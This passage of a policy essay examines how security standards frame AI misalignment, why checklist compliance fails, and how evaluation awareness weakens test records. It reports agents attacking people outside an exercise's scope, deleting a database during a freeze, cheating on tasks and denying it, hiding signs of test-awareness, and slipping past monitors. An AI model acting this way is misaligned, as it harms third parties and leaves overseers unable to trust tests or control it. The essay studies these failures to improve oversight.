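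MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, which arranges attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage. The test would delete little from it, and it would be unfair to call that dilution, since MITRE set out to catalogue what adversaries do. But this scope leaves gaps. Trend Micro, a security company, pointed out in 2024 that accidental cases of AI going rogue often match no ATLAS technique or OWASP vulnerability. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds that both ATLAS and the OWASP lists have limited coverage of agents.

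### How the meaning changes

Dilution can happen even if nobody opposes alignment research. Security people are trained to start from attackers. *Agentic AI*, from OWASP, explains threat modelling as "analyzing a system from an adversarial perspective", and an engineer who begins there will list what an intruder could make the agent do. Kumar and colleagues catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them no adversary had triggered the failure, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm, which is nearly half of the 184 harmful events in the catalogue. They also found that an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used security test for agents. The catalogue cannot give failure rates, because it contains only what people chose to disclose, and many of the 92 must be ordinary errors rather than misalignment. But an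 organisation that relied on such a test would be preparing for only about half of the recorded harmful events.

Merging misalignment with compromise also has practical appeal, because incident responders often have to act before they can tell the two apart. List editors merge categories for similar reasons. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes combining prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) into one item because researchers would disagree about where the hardest cases belonged.

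Treating misaligned agents as compromised ones causes harm during recovery. The usual procedure after a compromise is to remove the attacker's instructions and restore a clean copy of the system. If the agent is misaligned, the clean copy has the same fault. A team that followed a playbook for compromised agents could restore the email agent several times and lose the inbox each time.

The need for consensus probably plays a part as well, though proving it would require OWASP's drafting record. Everyone in a large group can agree that a compromised agent is a security problem, while "misaligned" invites argument about whether software has aims and whether the idea comes from science fiction. One of Sotiropoulos's slides is headed "'Deceptive' Behaviours not a Terminator Movie" and points to an OpenAI paper on why models make things up. The boldest wording is in an announcement by three authors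 and the most cautious is in a definition that many people reviewed. This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because people write announcements to attract attention.

Finally, vendors describe a problem in terms of what they already sell, as many commenters did in March. Palo Alto Networks follows every item on OWASP's list with a box on how its products help. Auth0 is unusually candid that identity software cannot stop three of the ten risks at the source, including flaws in third-party code. It does not count rogue agents among the three, and recommends revoking an agent's credentials when the agent shows signs of "goal drift", without explaining how anyone would recognise the signs. Microsoft observes that a system can be "working as designed" and still do things that a person would be unlikely to approve. It attributes this to unclear boundaries, broad permissions and loosely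 governed tools, all of which a customer can fix by changing settings.

### A taxonomy of attacks and a model with no attacker

The question of scope is sharpest in NIST's draft attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), which is still open for comment. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

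A model that misbehaves unprompted fits NIST's headings for type and stage, but leaves the headings about the attacker blank. Someone could fill those in by recording the model as a case of data poisoning, which would attribute its aims to an outsider. That would be dilution in the strict sense, because NIST's readers could then deal with misalignment by screening their training data for tampering.

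The other way to fill in the blanks is to treat the model as the attacker. Its knowledge would include whether it can recognise a test, and its capabilities would include its tools. AI control researchers already work this way, and it would be a faithful translation of misalignment into security terms. The heading for goals is difficult to fill in, because perhaps nobody knows what the model's goals are, or whether it has any. Researchers who start from misalignment choose other headings. *AM-Bench* (2026) adapts a framework that explains why people commit fraud, and sorts cases by the threat and opportunity the agent perceives and by its reasoning. An investigator with access to the agent's logs could fill in at least some of these headings without naming a final goal.

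Cisco has shown that an attack list can include autonomy failures without being rebuilt. The top-level categories in the second version of its taxonomy are objectives, such as hijacking an agent's goals, and they include a new one called "Agentic Autonomy Failures", with three techniques and eight subtechniques. The label fits awkwardly because an autonomy failure is hardly anyone's objective, but Cisco evidently preferred that to leaving the failures out.

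NIST may be less willing, and it could reasonably limit the taxonomy to attacks. Dilution would come later, if another document treated the taxonomy as a complete list of what can go wrong with agents. This is a real possibility because Hamin and co-authors intend the taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides, and NIST builds its control overlays from it. The January request in the Federal Register (2026) cited the taxonomy's previous edition as a NIST resource on agent hijacking.

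A comment asking for one sentence on scope would therefore be harder to refuse than one asking for a new category. The sentence could explain that agents sometimes cause the same harm without an attacker, and refer readers to the October guidance and to NIST's workshop report on incidents. The sentence would pass the deletion test only if the overlay drafters acted on it, but it would give them a reason to look elsewhere for controls, which they now lack.

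The comment would also reach people who know the subject. Hamin is very probably the Hamin who co-wrote NIST's digest of the March filings. Xander Davies, another author, works at the UK AI Security Institute, which studies misalignment. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, also an author, reviewed OWASP's Top 10. So did Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who wrote the 2025 edition of the taxonomy with Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The lists share reviewers and cite one another, so wording that one group accepts has a better chance with the next, and an omission can spread in the same way.

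### Limits on access

The head of a security team might reply that this doesn't matter much, because access limits restrain an agent whatever the cause of its behaviour. Auth0 says that even if the agent's "mind" is compromised, its "hands" are tied.

The reply is largely right, and the Replit case supports it. Replit's agent had been told to change nothing, but it could still delete the database. If somebody had removed that power during the freeze, the data would have survived, whatever the agent's motives. For a company deploying agents this year, limiting access is probably more useful than any alignment test on the market. An entry on rogue agents can dilute the meaning of misalignment and still be a good security entry, and an organisation that followed OWASP's advice would be safer.

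The limits can't show whether the model's aims are sound. An agent that has behaved well for a year under tight restrictions may have sound aims, or it may have had no opportunity to act on bad ones, and the logs would look the same in both cases. This becomes a problem when the company considers loosening the restrictions, because the usual argument for doing so is a year of good behaviour, and the company then takes a record that the limits may have produced as evidence of alignment.

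Some harm is also possible within any limits that leave the agent useful. Indexer's job was to rank documents, and it did its damage by ranking them. In Snyk's account, the investigators found that it was authenticated, used approved tools and broke no policy. Snyk also warns that other agents and staff come to depend on an agent's output while its permissions stay the same, so switching it off becomes harder every month. A company can therefore find nothing wrong in its quarterly reviews of an agent's access even as it becomes unable to do without the agent.

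Snyk proposes that companies write down what each agent is for, in a form that software can enforce, and admits that most teams have never done this for any system. Even with a perfect specification, the software would check whether the agent's actions match its stated purpose, so a model that keeps to that purpose only while someone is checking would pass.

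## Checklist compliance and how to write a requirement that tests something

Checklist compliance means meeting the listed items of a standard without reducing the risk that prompted it. It can happen even when nobody has diluted the standard's wording. Suppose a standard tells companies to test their agents for misaligned behaviour before letting them make payments. A company writes twenty prompts, runs its agent on them, sees nothing wrong and files a report. An auditor finds the report and ticks the item. The company has complied, but nobody knows much more about the agent than before.

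Some texts invite checklist compliance more than others. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, distinguishes process-based standards, which tell organisations to follow set procedures, from outcome-based standards, which set a result that a system must reach. "Test the agent for misaligned behaviour" is a process requirement. "The agent must stay within its spending limit in more than 999 of every 1,000 runs" is an outcome requirement. An auditor can check a process from paperwork, but may learn little about whether it worked. An outcome requirement is closer to what people care about, though Schiff warns that it can be hard to audit and easy to game. The October guidance on control incidents consists of practices, so it is a process document.

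### Evidence from other fields

Sociologists have studied checklist compliance in employment law for decades. Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 American organisations and reported in 1992 that many had responded to vague civil rights laws by creating equal-opportunity offices and rules, which were visible signs of compliance whether or not they changed who got hired. In 2011 she and her colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999, which found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. This is a bad sign for AI standards, because the judges were supposed to check what employers actually did and had begun to rely on the checklist.

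ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a process standard that sets no limits on pollution. Studies disagree about its effects. In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that, among more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, certified ones cut their emissions more than others. In 2012, Allen Blackman found that regulators fined certified Mexican plants about as often as similar uncertified ones. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's 2010 study of American facilities may explain part of the difference. They found that firms were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when government inspectors were watching them closely. If that is right, certification works best where somebody other than the certifier is also checking.

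The record in computer security is similar. In September 2013, assessors certified that the retailer Target met the payment-card industry's security standard. From late November, thieves copied the details of about 40 million cards from its tills, and staff did not act on warnings from the company's own detection software. Verizon, which investigates card breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had investigated in the previous ten years had fully met the standard when they were breached. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because the standard has hundreds of requirements and investigators who search a victim's network will nearly always find one that had lapsed.

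In 2020, Rock Stevens and colleagues reviewed the payment-card standard and two American standards, one for tax data and one for the electricity grid, to find what could still go wrong at an organisation that complied perfectly. They found 148 problems. Organisations that used the standards examined 49 of these and confirmed that 36 were present in their own systems.

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required federal agencies to certify their systems. The State Department told Congress in 2009 that it had spent $133 million over six years on about 95,000 pages of certification documents for about 150 systems. It had since begun scanning its computers every few days and grading each office on the results, and it reported that measured risk had fallen by nearly 90 per cent in a year. The department had designed the measure itself, and the GAO later pointed out that the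 tool covered Windows computers but not routers or switches. Even so, an office could not improve its score by writing longer documents, because the score came from scans of its computers.

The history of the surgical safety checklist suggests that when a checklist fails to help, the checklist itself may not be to blame. Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a checklist at eight hospitals around the world and reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Ontario then required its hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after adoption. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The first study had no control group, so it may have overstated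 the benefit. But its hospitals had also trained their surgical teams, while Ontario mostly tracked whether hospitals reported using the checklist.

The best evidence of a standard clearly reducing harm comes from California, where officials chose some workplaces for safety inspections at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson matched 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. They reported in 2012 that inspection cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspectors were public officials who looked at the workplace itself, generally without notice, and could impose fines. A requirement about misalignment should copy as much of this as possible, though inspecting without notice would be hard.

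### Why a model is harder to certify than a program

Certifying that a program lacks a known flaw is fairly simple. A tester sends the input that used to crash the program and checks whether it still does. If the developer has fixed the flaw, the same input will fail for an attacker too, because ordinary software does not behave differently for testers.

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when they were being tested. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met a strict numerical limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted between 5 and 35 times that limit. Software in the cars detected laboratory conditions, partly from the steering wheel not moving, and switched the pollution controls fully on. Engineers had to write that software, but a language model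 can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to.

The UK AI Security Institute's investigation of its July incident is the most detailed public study of how such models behave. Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run in simulation. On long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary that the model reads before continuing. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 statements indicating that the software maintainer Mythos 5 was about to attack was a real person with no part in the exercise.

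Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked after giving the right answer, but for some of them the gap between answer and action almost disappeared when the researchers reworded the question.

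An auditor could easily interview a model about its limits, but Mythos 5 would have done well in that interview. The auditor also can't rely on a model to confess. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another of the institute's studies cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack an outsider who was not part of the task. They ran each exercise several times on eight models and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider. They read the models' written reasoning to see why the models held back in the other runs.

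| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
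| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would both pass any threshold on this test. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. The score does not show why a model behaved well, and neither does an agent's record under tight access limits.

The table also shows that a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. Anthropic's rate fell from 60 per cent with Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent with Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. A company that had certified its agent on GPT-5.5 and then accepted each upgrade would have ended up running a very different agent under the same certificate.

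### How often models recognise a test

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models to identify tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did best. These models date from early 2026 at the latest, so current ones are probably better. But *EvalDetectBench* measures what models can do on request, and a model that can spot a test may not look for one unless asked.

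Another way is to read the model's reasoning during the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues analysed, but when they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named an alignment test in 45 per cent. Later Claude models suspected a test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the models' lower attack rates to better alignment.

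Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that has models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But in one task a model poured a liquid because it decided that the evaluation probably called for it. GPT-6 Astra behaved even more strangely. It concluded in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, yet it attacked the outsider in a third of runs. It might be more careful with a real person, but the models in the summer's incidents had wrongly decided that their victims were simulated.

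### What a clean test record proves

If testers run an agent 3,000 times and see no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 3,000 runs it gives 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

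Now suppose the model recognises 58 per cent of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. The figure comes from Apollo Research, which found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly mentioned being tested in 58 per cent of its scenarios, against 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, as Haykel (2025) reports in *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025*. The testers then learn nothing from the 1,740 recognised runs about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. They can use only the other 1,260, which give a bound of 3/1,260, or about 0.24 per cent, for those conditions. An agent that handles 10,000 payments a day could make up to 24 bad ones a day instead of 10. To get the bound back to 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 7,100 clean runs in total.

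| Share of 3,000 clean runs that the model recognised | Runs that still inform | 95% upper bound on the failure rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 22% | 2,340 | 0.13% |
| 58% | 1,260 | 0.24% |
| 90% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |

A recognition rate of 58 per cent therefore weakens the test record only moderately, and testers can compensate by running more tests. At rates above about 90 per cent, the record is nearly worthless.

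The calculation depends on several assumptions, and the least realistic is probably that the runs are independent. To get 3,000 runs, testers might write 100 situations and run each one 30 times. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the situation, this is closer to 100 observations, and the bound is about 3 per cent. If the model also recognises 58 of the 100 situations, the bound is about 7 per cent. The zero for Opus 5.5 in the British study came from 100 scenarios run three times each. Even without any recognition, that result is consistent with a failure rate of 1 per cent, or of about 3 per cent if each scenario counts only once.

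The calculation also assumes that the scorers notice every failure, that the unrecognised tests resemble the agent's real work, and that the agent behaves perfectly in the recognised runs. If recognition makes the model only somewhat more careful, the bound lies between 0.1 and 0.24 per cent. If a model misbehaves more because it thinks nothing is real, as GPT-6 Astra may have done, the test will overstate the danger.

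The 58 per cent is the hardest number to establish, because nobody can be sure which runs the model recognised as tests. Counting the runs where it mentions being tested in its reasoning gives only a minimum. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites British tests of two Claude models. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, against 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3 per cent of runs, against 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Going by unprompted mentions alone, a tester would have thought the problem was shrinking. Asking afterwards is not conclusive either, since the question may itself raise the suspicion.

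Researchers would like to tell directly from a model's internal activity whether it recognizes that it is being tested. To see whether this is possible, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to keep any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They then checked whether three families of methods for reading internal activity could predict the sign without being given its meaning. None did so reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. The result covers one specially trained model of modest size, but for now no standard could sensibly require such a detector.

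### Thresholds and who does the testing

An outcome threshold is the most direct remedy, and testers can already measure the outcome for some behaviour. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

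With differences this large, even a crude threshold, say 10 per cent, would separate models that a buyer ought to treat differently. Gray Swan also keeps its scenarios private, so developers cannot easily train on them. But 25 scenarios are too few to support a claim about rare failures, and the test measures only cheating, which is one possible sign of bad aims. When NIST analysed cheating in agent tests, staff checked each detected case by hand, but the agency warned that its tool could miss other cases and that the figures were not absolute claims about any model.

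For serious harms, the threshold would have to be much lower. The Princeton University filing to CAISI pointed to IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems that sets stricter failure targets where the consequences are worse. The filing's signatories thought that agents working unsupervised in critical infrastructure would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliable. By the rule of three, showing the higher figure would take 300,000 independent runs with no failures, none of which the agent recognised as a test. Nobody is likely to write that many realistic scenarios by hand, so testers would have to generate them automatically, as the British researchers did with their 100.

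Thresholds also need better experiments. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 paper in which British AI Security Institute researchers criticised many tests for scheming for lacking hypotheses and control conditions and relying on anecdotes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that some studies, including his own, did have strong controls, which the paper had acknowledged. José Orallo of Cambridge University thought researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely. Setting a threshold requires answers to both questions. Before a standards body adopts one, researchers should know which scenarios predict behaviour in real use and be able to show that a model was not simply following its instructions.

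Whoever runs the tests should not depend on the company being tested. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants there and reported the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

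This lesson is easy to apply to AI standards, because a drafter can specify who chooses and pays the tester without waiting for progress in alignment research. Testers' access to the companies' models is a separate negotiation. Research is still needed on whether two competent testers would get the same result. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could make some models look noticeably worse at spotting tests than they were, and that the choice of real conversations for comparison could change the ranking of models. Chemistry laboratories deal with this problem by measuring identical samples and comparing results. AI testers could do the same with one model and one written method before anyone accredits them. They also need secure places to work, since the July incident happened in an independent tester's own exercise.

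### Safety cases, incident reports and expiry dates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It suits misalignment better than a checklist does because the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. A safety case that relied on 3,000 clean runs would have to address whether the model recognized that it was being tested, and an assessor could reject it if it didn't. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, similarly argues that a score is not evidence until somebody has connected it to a claim, and the claim to a decision.

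British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the official review. The people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

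AI developers could make the same mistake with a year of good behaviour. Safety cases are more reliable today when they argue that the limits around a model would contain it even if it were misaligned, because testers can attack those limits and see whether they hold. Research has not yet produced evidence that an assessor could check for cases arguing that the model's aims are sound. OpenAI's September guidelines are an early attempt to work out what safety cases should contain. Before anyone standardises safety cases, researchers should find out whether assessors notice flaws, for example by giving them cases with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch.

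Incident reports cover real use as well as tests, but only if somebody notices the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from seven months earlier. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A smaller company with less computing power, or less willingness to look, would probably have reported three or none.

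Monitors may also fail to flag misbehavior they can see. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of the company's incidents, because the model had convinced itself that the target was simulated and the monitor would have read its reasoning. They found 15 types of plainly invalid reasoning in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. The most common was to treat a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as evidence that the maintainer wasn't real, though many human programmers have such files.

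A reporting standard therefore needs two research results first. The first is a severity scale that developers and regulators agree on, which NIST, NSA and CISA have listed as future work. The second is an estimate of how often monitors miss incidents, which a company could get by planting transcripts of known incidents among its logs. The Princeton signatories recommended aviation as the model. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. AI laboratories have no comparable protection, so they have more to lose by reporting than by keeping quiet.

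Review dates are the easiest remedy to write down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of shared research aims, treats approval of an agent as needing continual reassessment. The Princeton filing recommended retesting at regular intervals because each model update can change reliability. But a date alone is too weak. A one-year certificate for GPT-5.5 could have covered GPT-6 Astra, so approval should also lapse when the model changes. Researchers don't yet know how much of an old result still holds after a small update. Until they do, companies will either repeat the whole test every few weeks or persuade themselves that no update is large enough to require retesting.

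### A draft requirement

A requirement for agents that make payments could already use several of these remedies. It might require the company to obtain results from a tester that the developer neither chose nor paid. The tester would run the current version at least 3,000 times, across at least 300 scenarios that the developer had not seen. The tester would report every breach of the spending limit, how often the model mentioned a test, how often it identified one when asked afterwards, and why the model held back. The approval would lapse after six months or when the model changed, whichever came first.

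The numbers are arbitrary, and a committee would argue about them. But the lines about recognition and reasons for holding back pass the deletion test, because the tester would do less without them. Apollo Research and the Future of Life Institute both asked CAISI for tests that allow for recognition, and this is a modest start.

A company could still comply with little effort if the scenarios were too easy, because almost any agent would pass them. The tester could check for this by running the same scenarios on a model with a known problem, such as Mythos 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. If that model also passed, the tester would have to write harder scenarios.

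## Whether security language crowds out catastrophic risk

A company could meet that requirement honestly, with a tester it had not chosen and scenarios hard enough to catch Mythos 5, and its agents would make fewer bad payments. The requirement would not be diluted, because it would accurately describe agents that nobody has attacked and would pass the deletion test. But the officials who wrote it might come to think of misalignment as a payments problem and treat it as a matter for incident response, alongside server failures and stolen laptops.

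Many alignment researchers care about misalignment because they think it could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The catastrophic-risk framing presents misalignment in these terms. These researchers fear that officials who mostly hear about misalignment in security terms will stop considering measures that only the risk of catastrophe could justify.

### What each framing can justify

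The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA shows the natural limits of security language. Its strongest measures are shutting down an agent and pausing a project until the laboratory has strengthened its containment. None of the five stages includes a decision about whether to train a more capable model next, which is unsurprising because incident response exists to get an organisation safely back to work.

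People who want to go further doubt that there will always be a recovery stage. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has studied the subject for two decades, argues that AI progress will not stop at human level and that systems well beyond it will very probably pursue goals. With today's methods those will very probably be the wrong goals, so building such a system would be lethal. The paper calls for "a sufficiently aggressive policy response". The campaign group ControlAI is more specific, arguing on its website (*Superintelligent AI*) that no method exists to contain or control such a system and that governments must therefore stop anyone, anywhere, from creating one.

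| Measure | Can an official justify it in security terms? | Can an official justify it by catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting and logging what agents do | Yes | Yes, though it may not be enough |
| Pausing one project after an incident | Yes, until the laboratory has verified containment | Yes |
| Requiring government approval before release | Probably, as FedRAMP does for cloud services | Yes |
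| Pausing all of the most advanced development | Only if a specific threat is serious enough | Yes |
| Banning superintelligence permanently | Hardly | Yes |

The middle rows matter because the two framings overlap there. A security threshold can even lead to a halt in development. In August, Bilge (2026) reported in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a ControlAI newsletter, that OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI commits to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The consequence is drastic, but the company wrote the rule, judges whether it applies, and can change it. Bilge adds that OpenAI had reportedly dismantled the team that made those judgements.

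### The argument for crowding out

The worry depends on three premises:

1. The authors of security documents mainly admit harms that somebody can state for a particular system.
2. Officials have limited attention, so one framing displaces the other.
3. Policies that only the catastrophic framing supports then lose backing.

Events in 2025 and 2026 fit the claim about documents fairly well. They fit the claims about attention and backing much less well.

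### Harms that belong to a particular system

An auditor needs something to examine, but Bensinger and colleagues are writing about systems that nobody has built. The October definition covers only what particular agents have done, and the January request raised catastrophe only in connection with weapons.

That exception suggests that the drafters do not object to the subject of catastrophe itself. Security officials often write about nuclear and biological weapons. They include these dangers because someone can describe how the harm would happen, such as a model helping a person make a pathogen, and can test a given model for that ability. The warnings they receive about loss of control usually lack such a description. The steering committee that Congress created in section 1535 is a partial exception, since its members must plan for AI more advanced than any that exists. However, that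 requirement came from legislators, not standards staff.

Advocates could explain more of the route from AI capabilities to catastrophe. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, though he does not claim precision. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) starts by asking which capabilities an AI would need to do this, and thinks four types would be enough. A standards body could test a model for such capabilities, but the tests would not address Bensinger and colleagues' main worry, that a sufficiently capable system might find a route its testers had not listed.

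Alignment researchers also disagree with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, about whether anyone can list the routes in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that people could stay in control of it without "drastic policy interventions". After the summer's escapes they wrote a much longer piece, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). It looks for a middle ground between alignment researchers, who mostly saw the escapes as a failure of alignment, and security practitioners, who mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions.

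They partly agree with both sides. They think OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, and that known methods would have prevented its agents from hacking Hugging Face. But they also think that 30-year-old security practice does not solve the problem of controlling agents, which will get harder as agents improve. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, more research on control, usable tools based on that research, and organisational changes so that companies adopt the tools. They expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment. They also see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier", a phrase from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

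Kapoor and Narayanan side with security practitioners on catastrophic risk. They think alignment researchers treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because those researchers assume an endless list of risks. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. They consider this good practice, though alignment researchers fear it in security documents.

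Their best evidence is that the agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". Governments can deal with risks as they appear if dangerous behaviour always shows early and somebody notices it. But Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed a seven-month-old incident, and the British investigators found reasoning that a monitor would probably have believed. Verma, of the Institute for Security and Technology, makes the general point from within the security field that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. This argument uses only ordinary security ideas, yet it undermines any reassurance officials might take from a list of containment measures. If detection keeps falling behind capability, early warnings will become less reliable as agents become more dangerous. That would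 strengthen the case for slowing development, even if nobody mentioned extinction.

Kapoor and Narayanan's change of mind also bears on crowding out. They admit they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures against loss of control. Interpreting the summer's events in security terms moved these two prominent sceptics towards more intervention, though they remain far from supporting a ban.

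### Officials' limited attention

Whether one framing of a subject crowds out another is hard to say, and probably depends on where in government the officials work. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that governments handle most subjects in parallel, through specialized agencies and committees, while presidents, prime ministers and whole legislatures take up only a few at a time. If so, NIST's staff can write about agent logs for years without taking up any of the president's attention. Competition between framings would be strongest among top leaders or inside an agency with a narrow mandate.

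There is some sign of crowding out in the debate among experts. In September, CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) quoted cybersecurity specialists who rejected "AI doomer" narratives and thought that people could largely control the danger with familiar security and policy choices. They treated the existence of security measures as a reason to be less alarmed. But these were specialists speaking to the trade press, and it would be stronger evidence if a minister turned down limits on development because security work already dealt with the danger. Officials also struggle to choose between risks. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a British government that in October could not agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

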